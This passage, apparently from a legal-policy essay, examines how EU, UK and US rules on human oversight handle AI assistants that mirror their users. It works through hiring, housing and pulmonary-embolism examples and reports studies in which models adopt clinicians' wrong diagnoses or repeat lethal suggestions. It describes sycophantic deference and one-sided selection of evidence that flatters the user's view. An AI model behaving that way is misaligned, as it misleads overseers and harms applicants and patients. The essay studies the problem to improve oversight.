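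Article 9 requires tests suited to the system's intended purpose, but the provider defines that purpose. If the purpose is to find applicants the manager will want to interview, the obvious measure of success is how often she agrees with the ranking, and a system that mirrored her perfectly would score 100%. If the purpose is to find applicants who will do the job well, mirroring her is a defect. A provider that chose the first purpose would still have to consider discrimination, but could regard the mirroring as the product working properly.

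A provider might also try to avoid the high-risk duties altogether through Article 6(3), which exempts some systems that the provider itself judges to pose no significant risk. One exemption covers tools that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and are not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A program that tells the manager whether today's choice is consistent with her earlier ones comes close to qualifying, and it would be nearly a pure mirror. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on tools covered by this exemption even if the tools are only meant to support them. But listed systems that profile people can't use the exemption, so most software that evaluates applicants would not qualify.

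### Accuracy and feedback loops

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. An average figure could hide mirroring. Suppose two managers each consider ten men and ten women for interviews. One manager's assistant selects five men and three women, and the other's selects three men and five women. Together, the assistants select 40% of each sex, so a fairness report would show balance. Yet each assistant selects one sex at 60% of the other's rate. The provider would need to report results for individual users to reveal this.

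Article 15 also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, particularly those that arise from "their interaction with natural persons". This is the closest the Act comes to describing the problem. If an applicant's score changes because the manager has hinted that she likes him, the system is inconsistent because of its interaction with a person. But *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. A provider could argue that an assistant's performance is not disrupted when it adapts to its user as designed.

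A more specific rule covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. The provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs. The recruitment assistant has such a loop because its rankings determine whom the manager considers, and her decisions then shape the next ranking.

An invented example shows how quickly this can amplify a modest preference. Applicants from universities A and B are equally good, but the manager approves 60% of those she sees from A and 40% of those from B. The first shortlist is split evenly between the two universities. The assistant then matches A's share of each new shortlist to A's share of her latest approvals.

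| Round | A's share of the shortlist | A's share of her approvals | Share of the shortlist she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 52% |
| 3 | 69% | 77% | 54% |
| 4 | 77% | 84% | 55% |
| 5 | 84% | 88% | 57% |

Her preference never changes, but by the fifth round nearly nine in ten of the people she approves come from A. She also approves more of each list, so the assistant appears to be improving.

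Article 15 clearly covers a system that updates its own model in this way. It is less clear whether a system "continues to learn" if its model stays fixed and the software only adds a stored profile of the manager to each prompt, although the effect could be the same. There may be no feedback loop at all when a chatbot agrees that Anna is the strongest applicant because the manager said so in her question.

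### What the employer must do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not require them to be independent of the person using the system, so the company could choose the hiring manager to oversee her own assistant.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a structure that would help. It separates the "task layer" (the AI and the people who do the job with it) from an "oversight layer" that monitors both. In its medical example, a radiologist uses AI to read scans, and a senior radiologist audits the decisions. The paper also recommends "systemic" oversight of many decisions together, which can reveal problems that can't be seen in any single case. In the recruitment example, someone in human resources could compare the manager's shortlists with her colleagues' and notice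 that hers draw mostly on two universities.

The deployer must also ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. One manager's past choices are arguably input data. Whether they satisfy this duty also depends on how the provider has described the purpose, because they represent her taste but not everyone who could do the job.

Employers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them. An auditor could use detailed logs to rerun a ranking without the manager's profile and see what changes. But six months may be too short to learn whether the people she hired performed well, and nobody will learn how the rejected applicants would have done.

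*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act, allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A company could therefore check each manager's assistant for discrimination. But the regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development.

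### Why the ban on manipulation doesn't fit

Article 5 of the Act bans some AI systems that manipulate people. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The techniques must also lead that person to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

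The manager's assistant would probably not meet this test, because the manager would have made the same decision anyway. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the underlying goal as preserving people's ability to make autonomous decisions, and an agreeable assistant appears to leave her autonomy intact. The harm falls mainly on applicants, who never used the system.

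The ban might still apply in an extreme case. Suppose a provider deliberately trained its assistant to invent evidence for whatever the manager seemed to want, because this kept customers loyal. If she had been unsure about an applicant and rejected him because of the false evidence, the assistant would have deceived her into a decision she might not otherwise have made. Sycophancy that is an unintended effect of training is much harder to describe as a purposeful technique, although a regulator could still ask whether it was deceptive.

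### Two reviewers and one assistant

The two-person rule for biometric identification is the only part of Article 14 that explicitly requires separate judgments. Suppose a stadium's cameras flag a man as a banned fan, and two security officers must confirm the match before anyone stops him. If each officer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1% of false matches.

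Suppose both officers ask the same mirroring assistant for help, and it repeats the first officer's conclusion to the second. The rule then loses much of its value. If the second officer follows that conclusion half the time and judges independently the other half, both officers will confirm 5.5% of false matches (0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1)). If she always follows it, they will confirm 10%, the same as one officer working alone. A court could well decide that neither arrangement counts as *separate* verification.

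An assistant that keeps the two officers' conversations separate does less harm, since it only repeats each officer's opinion to that officer. But it could still discourage them from looking again. If this doubled each officer's error rate to 20%, and their errors were independent, they would jointly confirm 4% of false matches. Their errors may not be independent, though, because both officers start from the same alert. Each may ask, "This is the banned man, isn't it?", and the assistant may agree with both of them.

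The two-person rule therefore works best if the officers examine the images without the assistant, or at least record their conclusions before consulting it. The rule does not help in the recruitment example, where only one manager is required.

### Do the broad duties already cover mirroring?

A defender of the Act could reply that a law for every kind of AI shouldn't have to name each way a system can fail. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann) emphasises that providers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art. Sycophancy is well documented, researchers have published ways to measure it, and a recruitment assistant that copies a manager's prejudice threatens fundamental rights. On this view, a provider that fails to test for sycophancy has already broken Article 9, and probably Article 15.

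I think this is a fair reading of the law, and it gives regulators enough to act on. It is less convincing as a prediction of what providers will do. Most providers of recruitment software assess their own compliance. They are likely to test for the problems that their customers, regulators and technical standards mention, and automation bias is the one named in Article 14.

Much may therefore depend on the standards. These are voluntary, but a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Commission calls them "decisive for legal certainty". The European standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, and the delay was one of the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards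 available by the end of 2026.

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard on risk management, *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for comment in May. In August, DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment until 7 October. Its table of contents lists clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias, and the independence of people who review biometric matches. No heading mentions confirmation bias or systems that defer to their users.

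A test for automation bias might not detect mirroring. One common method is to plant wrong recommendations and count how many the user catches. If the planted mistakes are weak applicants whom the manager would never have chosen, she will catch them and pass. The test would not reveal the strong applicants whom she and the assistant both overlook.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to the latest research on how people interact with AI, including all relevant cognitive biases. This would cover confirmation bias, but mirroring is also a property of the software, so the standards should require testing the software too. A provider could swap in an opposite profile, as with DARPA's triage algorithms, and check that the assistant's assessment of each applicant's qualifications stays the same.

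## Data protection law and "meaningful" human involvement

The AI Act mostly places duties on the companies that build and use AI systems. European data protection law also gives rights to the people affected by decisions, such as the applicants the hiring manager rejected. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a loan or a benefit would normally count.

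An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

All these protections depend on the word "solely". If a human plays a real part in the decision, Article 22 doesn't apply. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think that most uses of AI probably fall outside the rule for this reason, and that the public may learn little about them.

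### When a human's part counts as real

The EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that human oversight must be more than a token gesture, so an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having a clerk click "approve". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply the machine's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

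The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in a case about credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent it a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

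In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this argument. The referring German court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the credit score was poor. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, since the credit agency would not be the decision-maker and the lender would not know how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU also called Article 22 a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

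SCHUFA calculated its scores from data about borrowers, independently of what any loan officer thought. The danger in that case was that the bank would follow the score without making its own judgment.

### Reform in Britain and Brussels

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations specifying which cases qualify. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the change took effect on 5 February 2026 and turned a general ban with narrow exceptions into a more permissive system based on safeguards.

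The Act's test for human involvement is much easier for the intelligence services to meet. It treats their decisions as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. The services would therefore meet the test even if the officer who could have objected never opened the file.

For everyone else, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, published draft guidance in March. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that a reviewer should:

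- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

Reviewers should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some people with no human involvement at all. The organisation should also record how the human took part. In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement.

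The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO seems not to have published a final version by early December. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently.

The EU has debated a similar loosening. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws, would have turned Article 22 from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of conditions for making them. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that companies could also have relied on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. In February, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection authorities, called for clarification to make the changes "meaningful and legally sound".

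Member states' governments then dropped the change from a draft compromise, the digital rights network EDRi reported in March in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). They agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, but the European Parliament did not yet have one (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). Article 22 therefore keeps its original wording for now. The proposal would have made little difference to mirroring, because it too was limited to solely automated decisions.

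### A caseworker and her assistant

Suppose a man applies to his local council for housing support. The caseworker sees irregular deposits in his bank statements, suspects he has a job he hasn't declared, and writes this in her notes. The deposits are loans from his sister. The council's AI assistant processes the notes with the rest of the file and reports a high risk of undeclared income. The caseworker spends half an hour on the file, sees that the report matches her suspicion, and refuses the application.

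She passes nearly all of the ICO's tests. She looked at the evidence before the decision took effect, and she had the authority to grant the application. Her opinion shaped both the assistant's report and the final decision, which is more influence than the guidance provides for. She is most likely to fail the training requirement, because she arguably doesn't understand the assistant's limitations if she doesn't know that its reports follow her notes. This limitation isn't in the guidance, so her employer may never think to teach it.

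The EU guidelines and the British rules are meant to expose a person who merely passes on the machine's answer. Both require the human to be independent of the machine, but neither requires the machine's advice to be independent of the human. In this case the machine repeated her own answer back to her, so her involvement looks complete.

Part of the ICO's guidance could be read to excuse the assistant. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and its software applies that rule, the ICO considers the decision to be the human's. By the same reasoning, an assistant that fully mirrors the caseworker decides nothing. That is a fair description of what happened, but in the man's file the assistant's output appears as a separate assessment that supports the caseworker's opinion.

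If he appeals, a panel that gives the assessment any weight of its own will count the caseworker's suspicion twice. A new caseworker may do the same, particularly if she puts the old notes through the same assistant. British law lets the police withhold the usual safeguards to protect an investigation, provided they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and with meaningful human involvement. If an assistant mirrors the officer who reconsiders the decision, the review could meet that condition without testing the original suspicion.

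The man has other rights. The GDPR requires organisations to process personal data fairly and transparently and to keep it accurate. He can also ask for a copy of his data. He could argue that "high risk of undeclared income" is inaccurate if the file presents it as the finding of a separate assessment. But he would first need to suspect that the assistant had repeated the caseworker's view, and he has no specific right to an explanation of the assistant's logic unless the decision was solely automated.

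The SCHUFA ruling might help him if he can show that the council refuses nearly everyone whom the assistant rates as high-risk. This resembles the evidence about the German banks, and a court that looked only at the pattern might treat the rating as an automated decision. He would then be entitled to an explanation of its logic, which might reveal the role of the notes. But the ruling's phrase "draws strongly" suggests that the score must influence the decision, and here the caseworker's opinion influenced both the score and the decision. The CJEU was also concerned with a gap that arises when an outside company supplies the score. A court could reasonably conclude that a human had made this decision and that Article 22 did not apply.

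### Why the override rate cannot settle the matter

A regulator who can't watch every caseworker may look at how often they reject the system's recommendations. In 2019, the ICO suggested that organisations monitor this rate. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the ICO's advice to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The evidence of assessment matters because a low rejection rate has several possible causes.

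Suppose the caseworker and her assistant are each right 80% of the time, like the officer and her advisor in the earlier example. They will disagree in 32% of cases if they judge independently, in 16% if one copies the other in half of the cases, and never if one always copies the other.

The override rate is the same whether the caseworker copies the assistant or the assistant copies her, so a regulator who sees 16% can't tell which is happening. A very low rate isn't necessarily bad either, since a caseworker and an assistant who both have excellent judgment will seldom disagree. The table shows three ways to get an override rate of about 2%, assuming the caseworker's view prevails whenever the two differ.

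| What produces the 2% rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both judge independently, and each is right 99% of the time | 10 |
| Each is right 80% of the time, but the caseworker approves about 94% of recommendations without thinking | 200 |
| Each is right 80% of the time, but the assistant repeats the caseworker's view in about 94% of cases | 200 |

The number of mistakes distinguishes the excellent pair from the other two, but it doesn't show whether the caseworker or the assistant is copying. As with the hiring manager, time records would show only hurried approvals.

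People can also rarely override an algorithm for reasons unrelated to whether they agree with it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. A low override rate there would have reflected the managers' policies more than the quality of the algorithm or the advisers' judgment.

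Setting a minimum override rate would not solve the problem either. Suppose a developer takes an assistant that fully mirrors the caseworker and makes it contradict her at random in 32% of cases. It would then disagree with her as often as an independent assistant would, but it would be as likely to object when she is right as when she is wrong. Its accuracy would fall from 80% to about 61%, so the change would show up in a check of its accuracy but not in a check of the override rate.

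Appeals offer better evidence because they show which decisions were mistaken. Suppose a tribunal overturns 50 of the council's refusals and upholds 300, and the council has kept a record of the assistant's original advice. If the assistant advised against 30 of the overturned refusals (60%) and 30 of the upheld ones (10%), its objections helped distinguish mistaken refusals from sound ones. If it advised against one of the overturned refusals and six of the upheld ones (2% of each group), its objections didn't help to tell them apart.

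This check misses mistaken approvals, because hardly anyone appeals against a benefit they shouldn't have received. It also misses many mistaken refusals, because many people who could win never appeal. The tribunal may also have trusted the assistant's report, in which case some of the 300 refusals it upheld will be wrong. A council that wants an answer sooner would have to vary the caseworker's apparent opinion and see whether the assistant's assessment changes.

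### What officials do with advice that suits them

Officials can also turn independent advice into something close to a mirror by following it only when it fits what they already think. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) tested for this "selective adherence" in the Netherlands. Participants decided on teachers' contracts with the help of predictions of each teacher's performance. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from human experts.

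In the first experiment, the 605 participants showed no sign of following the algorithm more readily than the experts. Neither did the 904 participants in the second, but they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Whether that advice came from the algorithm or the experts made no significant difference.

The pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which tested 1,345 civil servants. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, awareness can help, though the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts. The pattern may also have been absent because civil servants behave differently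 from the public.

Human oversight also failed to prevent discrimination by an ordinary AI system in a Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants were as likely to follow unfair AI recommendations as fair ones. Participants who used the fair system made choices that were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected their decisions.

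Neither team tested an advisor that adapted to its user, so these results are only indirect evidence about mirroring. The fair system improved decisions because its recommendations were independent of the person receiving them. If it had learned each professional's preferences, it would probably have lost much of that benefit, and the professionals would have had fewer recommendations to reject.

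Selective adherence is also easier to detect than mirroring. Suppose caseworkers override 5% of recommendations to refuse minority applicants and 15% of recommendations to refuse other applicants. An auditor who compares the two rates will see that something is wrong. If the assistant has already adjusted its recommendations to the caseworkers' prejudice, the override rate may be close to zero for both groups. The auditor would then have to compare the decisions themselves and work out whether the groups' circumstances explained any difference.

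### The case for a named decision-maker

A defender of these laws could say that they were never meant to guarantee a second opinion. The CJEU described the purpose of Article 22 as protecting people against the particular risks of automated processing. If a caseworker refuses an application because of her own unfounded suspicion, that is an ordinary human error, and the applicant can appeal, complain, or sue for discrimination under other laws. On this view, he needs data protection law to ensure that a named person made the decision and can be asked to justify it.

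This is a serious argument, and mirroring arguably strengthens it. The caseworker made the decision herself with the mirroring assistant, whereas an independent system that she followed without thinking would in effect have made it for her.

Caputo (2026), writing about American government agencies in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, distinguishes two things that outsiders need to hold officials to account. They must be able to identify who is responsible for a decision and to understand the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind it. The housing file fully meets the first need. The argument falls short on the second, because anyone reading the file would think that the refusal rested on a caseworker's judgment and a separate analysis of the bank statements.

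The applicant may therefore be worse off than if the caseworker had decided alone. With only her suspicion to rely on, she might have phoned him to ask about the deposits. An appeal panel would have treated her view as one person's opinion. The council might also have kept a second caseworker to check refusals if it hadn't believed the assistant was doing this.

The GDPR's explanatory recitals suggest that its drafters cared about more than who is responsible for a decision. Recital 71, which the CJEU relied on, calls for measures to minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects when organisations use profiling. Naming a responsible official achieves neither aim if she repeats her own mistake with a computer's support.

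Even someone who thinks the law should protect only ownership has reason to want a more accurate record. The ICO already advises organisations to record how the human took part in the decision. It could also ask them to record her part in the advice by keeping the notes and questions she gave the assistant. An appeal panel could then see that the suspicion about the deposits began with the caseworker, and that nobody had asked the man where the money came from.

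## US medical software law and the doctor's independent review

The test in American medical software law is whether a doctor can "independently" check the software's reasoning, which differs from the test in data protection law of whether a human played a real part in a decision. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including much of the software that helps diagnose or treat disease, and many devices need its clearance or approval before they go on sale. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision-support software for health professionals out of the legal definition of a device, so developers can sell that software without going through the FDA.

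The agency's current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains that software must meet all four of the Act's criteria to qualify:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical studies.
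3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to enable the professional "to independently review the basis for such recommendations that such software presents". The aim must not be that she "rely primarily on any of such recommendations" when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

In the fourth criterion, "independently" describes the doctor's review, so the software does not have to reach its recommendation independently of her. A doctor who had a diagnosis in mind before opening the software isn't relying primarily on its recommendation, so a mirroring assistant seems to meet this criterion rather easily.

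### The 2022 guidance and the 2026 revision

The FDA published its first final interpretation of the criteria in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that this interpretation drew criticism, and the agency issued a revised version on 6 January 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner said the aim of the revision was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

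The revision loosened the third criterion. According to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, the new guidance more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation rather than a list of options. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. The National Law Review reports that the agency also removed most of the language that made software for urgent decisions automatically fail the third criterion. Software for urgent decisions still fails the fourth, because the doctor is unlikely to have time for a review.

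To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose and intended users, identify the information it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also point out gaps in the patient's data. Developers may take a different approach if it still allows independent review. Like Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the guidance identifies automation bias as a danger, and its recommendations are meant to help doctors avoid deferring too readily to the software.

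### An embolism and a one-sided list

Suppose a man visits an outpatient clinic after three weeks of mild breathlessness. His doctor tells her AI assistant that she suspects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot blocking an artery in the lungs. The assistant agrees and lists three findings from his record: a recent long flight, a fast pulse and a raised D-dimer (a blood marker of clotting). For each, it cites a real paper linking the finding to embolism.

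The record also lists a heart attack two years ago, breathlessness that is worse when he lies flat, and swelling in both ankles. These suggest heart failure, but the assistant's output omits all of them, along with the fact that D-dimer rises in many other conditions.

The doctor can open every paper and check every finding against the record, and all of it will be correct. She has then independently reviewed the basis the software presents, as envisaged in the Act. But the assistant selected those papers and findings to fit her suspicion, and checking them can't show her what it left out.

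The omission can greatly change the doctor's estimate. Suppose a clot was 25% likely (odds of 1 to 3) before she considered these six findings. If each of the three listed findings doubles the odds and each of the three omitted ones halves them, the full record leaves the odds at 1 to 3. A doctor who considers only the list reaches 8 to 3, or 73%, without misjudging anything she has seen.

The doctor could read the whole record herself, but doctors use such software partly to avoid that. A doctor who already suspects a clot may also read the record with that diagnosis in mind. A scan would probably correct the diagnosis, but by then the patient might have had unnecessary radiation and a blood thinner while his heart failure went untreated.

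A tool built for emergency departments would probably fall outside the exemption, since a suspected embolism there is urgent. The FDA might reach the same conclusion about a tool used in the clinic. But an assistant could be just as selective about a slower disease, where the doctor would clearly have time for a review.

### Do medical models follow the doctor?

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* tested eight models in 21 configurations on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, running each case 20 times. In one condition, the model also received a clinician's list of possible diagnoses from which the researchers had removed the correct one. The model's own list then included the correct diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average, even though the researchers had instructed it not to mimic the clinician. When the clinician's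 list contained the correct diagnosis, the model's list included it 20.4 points more often, but some of this gain probably came from copying.

The researchers also had a simulated clinician argue, with reasons, for a different diagnosis from the one the model had chosen.

| Model | Points lost when the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis | Switched when the model was wrong and the clinician right | Switched when the model was right and the clinician wrong |
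|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.8 | 100% | 97% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 17.2 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 11.7 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 10.4 | 86% | 46% |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 3.9 | 12% | 7% |

GPT-4o switched to the clinician's answer almost regardless of whether she was right, so by Goldman's measure its agreement was almost no evidence that she was. GPT-5 with reasoning switched in about 27% of the cases where the clinician was right and 6% or 7% of those where she was wrong. Its agreement was therefore some evidence that she was right, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the correct arguments.

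Some models also repeated dangerous suggestions. The researchers added next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose, and doctors rated how much harm each could do. Of the steps that could cause death, GPT-4o repeated 78% in at least one run and GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting repeated 26%. The researchers think this copying is harder to notice than open agreement because the model presents the clinician's ideas as its own analysis.

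An argument sways a model more than a bare opinion does. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, Qwen3.7-plus and Claude Sonnet 5 on 308 exam-style questions. When an attending physician (a fully trained doctor) stated a different answer without giving reasons, the models switched to it 5% to 7% of the time. But when the researchers invented a plausible argument for a wrong answer, the models gave up about 30% of their correct answers. A doctor who mentions the flight and the D-dimer is therefore more likely to sway her assistant than one who only says "embolism".

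The physician's reputation matters too. When Zhu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases, it abandoned 11.1% of its correct answers, up from 1.6%. It also accepted 70% of corrections to its own mistakes, up from 32%, so some deference to a good record is reasonable.

Rank and persistence together had a much larger effect on some older models. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 800 cases. After three rounds of pressure from a "Chief of Medicine", GPT-4o abandoned 96% of its correct answers, compared with 16% when the user just kept asking it to check. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were much steadier across kinds of pressure.

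The most recent study, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), found that nine models adopted a patient's mistaken diagnosis 23.2% of the time after three turns of pressure. The rate rose to 32.1% when the mistake closely resembled the correct diagnosis, as a doctor's mistake often would. Even the two best performers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, sometimes adopted the mistaken diagnosis.

These experiments mostly scored the diagnoses and next steps that models proposed, not which findings and references they showed. A model could score well by keeping heart failure on its list while making a one-sided case for embolism. Conlon and Schwardmann found that chatbots favour arguments on the user's side, but their participants weren't doctors making diagnoses.

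### When the doctor commits first

A doctor can prevent mirroring more reliably by recording her diagnosis first and having the software answer without seeing it. Telling the software to ignore her view may not work. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 doctors to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion. Those who formed an opinion first pasted their answers into the software, which had been told to analyse the case before considering those answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the software's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time if it had seen them and 3% if it had not. The researchers decided to check this only after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, so the result needs confirmation.

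The software still helped doctors despite the copying. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they went first and 85% when the AI went first, though the difference between the last two could be due to chance. But nearly all doctors in both groups (97% and 96%) agreed that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their diagnoses. Their confidence apparently didn't depend on how much of the AI's answer had come from them.

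Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested the stricter routine in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Forty-six physicians answered multiple-choice questions about skin conditions, then saw an answer and references from software that had no access to their choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. No group reconsidered its answers without the software, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

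The physicians also rated whether each reference supported the software's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was initially right and the software was wrong. Physicians who thought at least one reference supported the software's wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't control which references looked convincing. But the physicians were doing roughly what the fourth criterion describes, and reviewing the basis for the software's answer often failed to protect them from its errors, even though the software had not mirrored them.

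Keeping the doctor's view from the software may also withhold useful information. She could share her reasons after the software has saved its first answer. If she has to share them at the start, admitting doubt may help. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, adding a statement that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning recovered the correct diagnoses that three models had lost, without reducing the benefit of a good list.

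### Could the guidance require the missing alternatives?

The guidance doesn't expressly require software to show the diagnoses it left out or the evidence against its recommendation, but parts of it support doing so. The FDA says recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". One of its examples of acceptable software ranks cancer drugs, shows the doctor how it selected the studies it relies on, and gives each drug's warnings. In another example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the fourth criterion partly because the doctor cannot tell which key variables influenced the recommendations.

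If the doctor's suspicion changed what the assistant showed her, her suspicion was one of those variables. This is probably the best argument for disclosure under the current text. On this reading, the developer would have to tell her that her opinion affects what the assistant shows her, but not necessarily show her the evidence for heart failure.

A developer could reply that the passage about omissions concerns the information going into the software, and that the assistant had the patient's full record. The FDA also wants developers to avoid information overload, and it accepts a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". But an assistant may rate heart failure as improbable because the doctor has already settled on a clot. The guidance also isn't binding. The FDA could reasonably ask for the strongest contrary evidence, but a developer that refused would have a respectable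 case.

A hospital group and a senator have already accused the FDA of overreach. The Federation of American Hospitals (FAH, 2020) objected that an earlier draft of the guidance strayed from the language of the statute. Senator Bill Cassidy, then the senior Republican on the Senate's health committee, asked in a letter about the 2022 guidance what justified expanding the FDA's authority and what evidence the agency had reviewed on automation bias (Senate HELP Committee, 2024). Both complaints were about the FDA's general approach, but they would apply more strongly to a disclosure duty that the Act never mentions.

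A tool that listed every possible cause of breathlessness would also be impractical, because there are dozens and doctors would soon stop reading it. Even a correct warning can get lost in a long answer. For *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed ten responses in which GPT-5 had addressed a false assumption in a patient's question, and in three of them the correction took up 5% of the text or less. A line about heart failure at the bottom of a page on embolism might satisfy a disclosure rule without changing the doctor's mind.

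A narrower duty would avoid most of this. The software could show the most likely alternative, and the findings that best support it, next to its main recommendation. In the example, one sentence would be enough to point out that swollen ankles and breathlessness when lying flat suggest heart failure. The software would need to choose the alternative before it learned what the doctor suspected. Otherwise it could offer her a weak alternative to embolism, such as a panic attack, and still leave out heart failure.

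## Relying on an adviser who agrees: the 2002 interrogation memos and the rules on independent advice

Officials had advisers who told them what they wanted to hear long before software could. Courts and legislatures have therefore already had to decide when someone can excuse an unlawful act by citing advice, and whether it matters that the adviser knew which answer that person wanted. One of the best-documented American cases concerns the interrogation of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

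### The August 2002 memos

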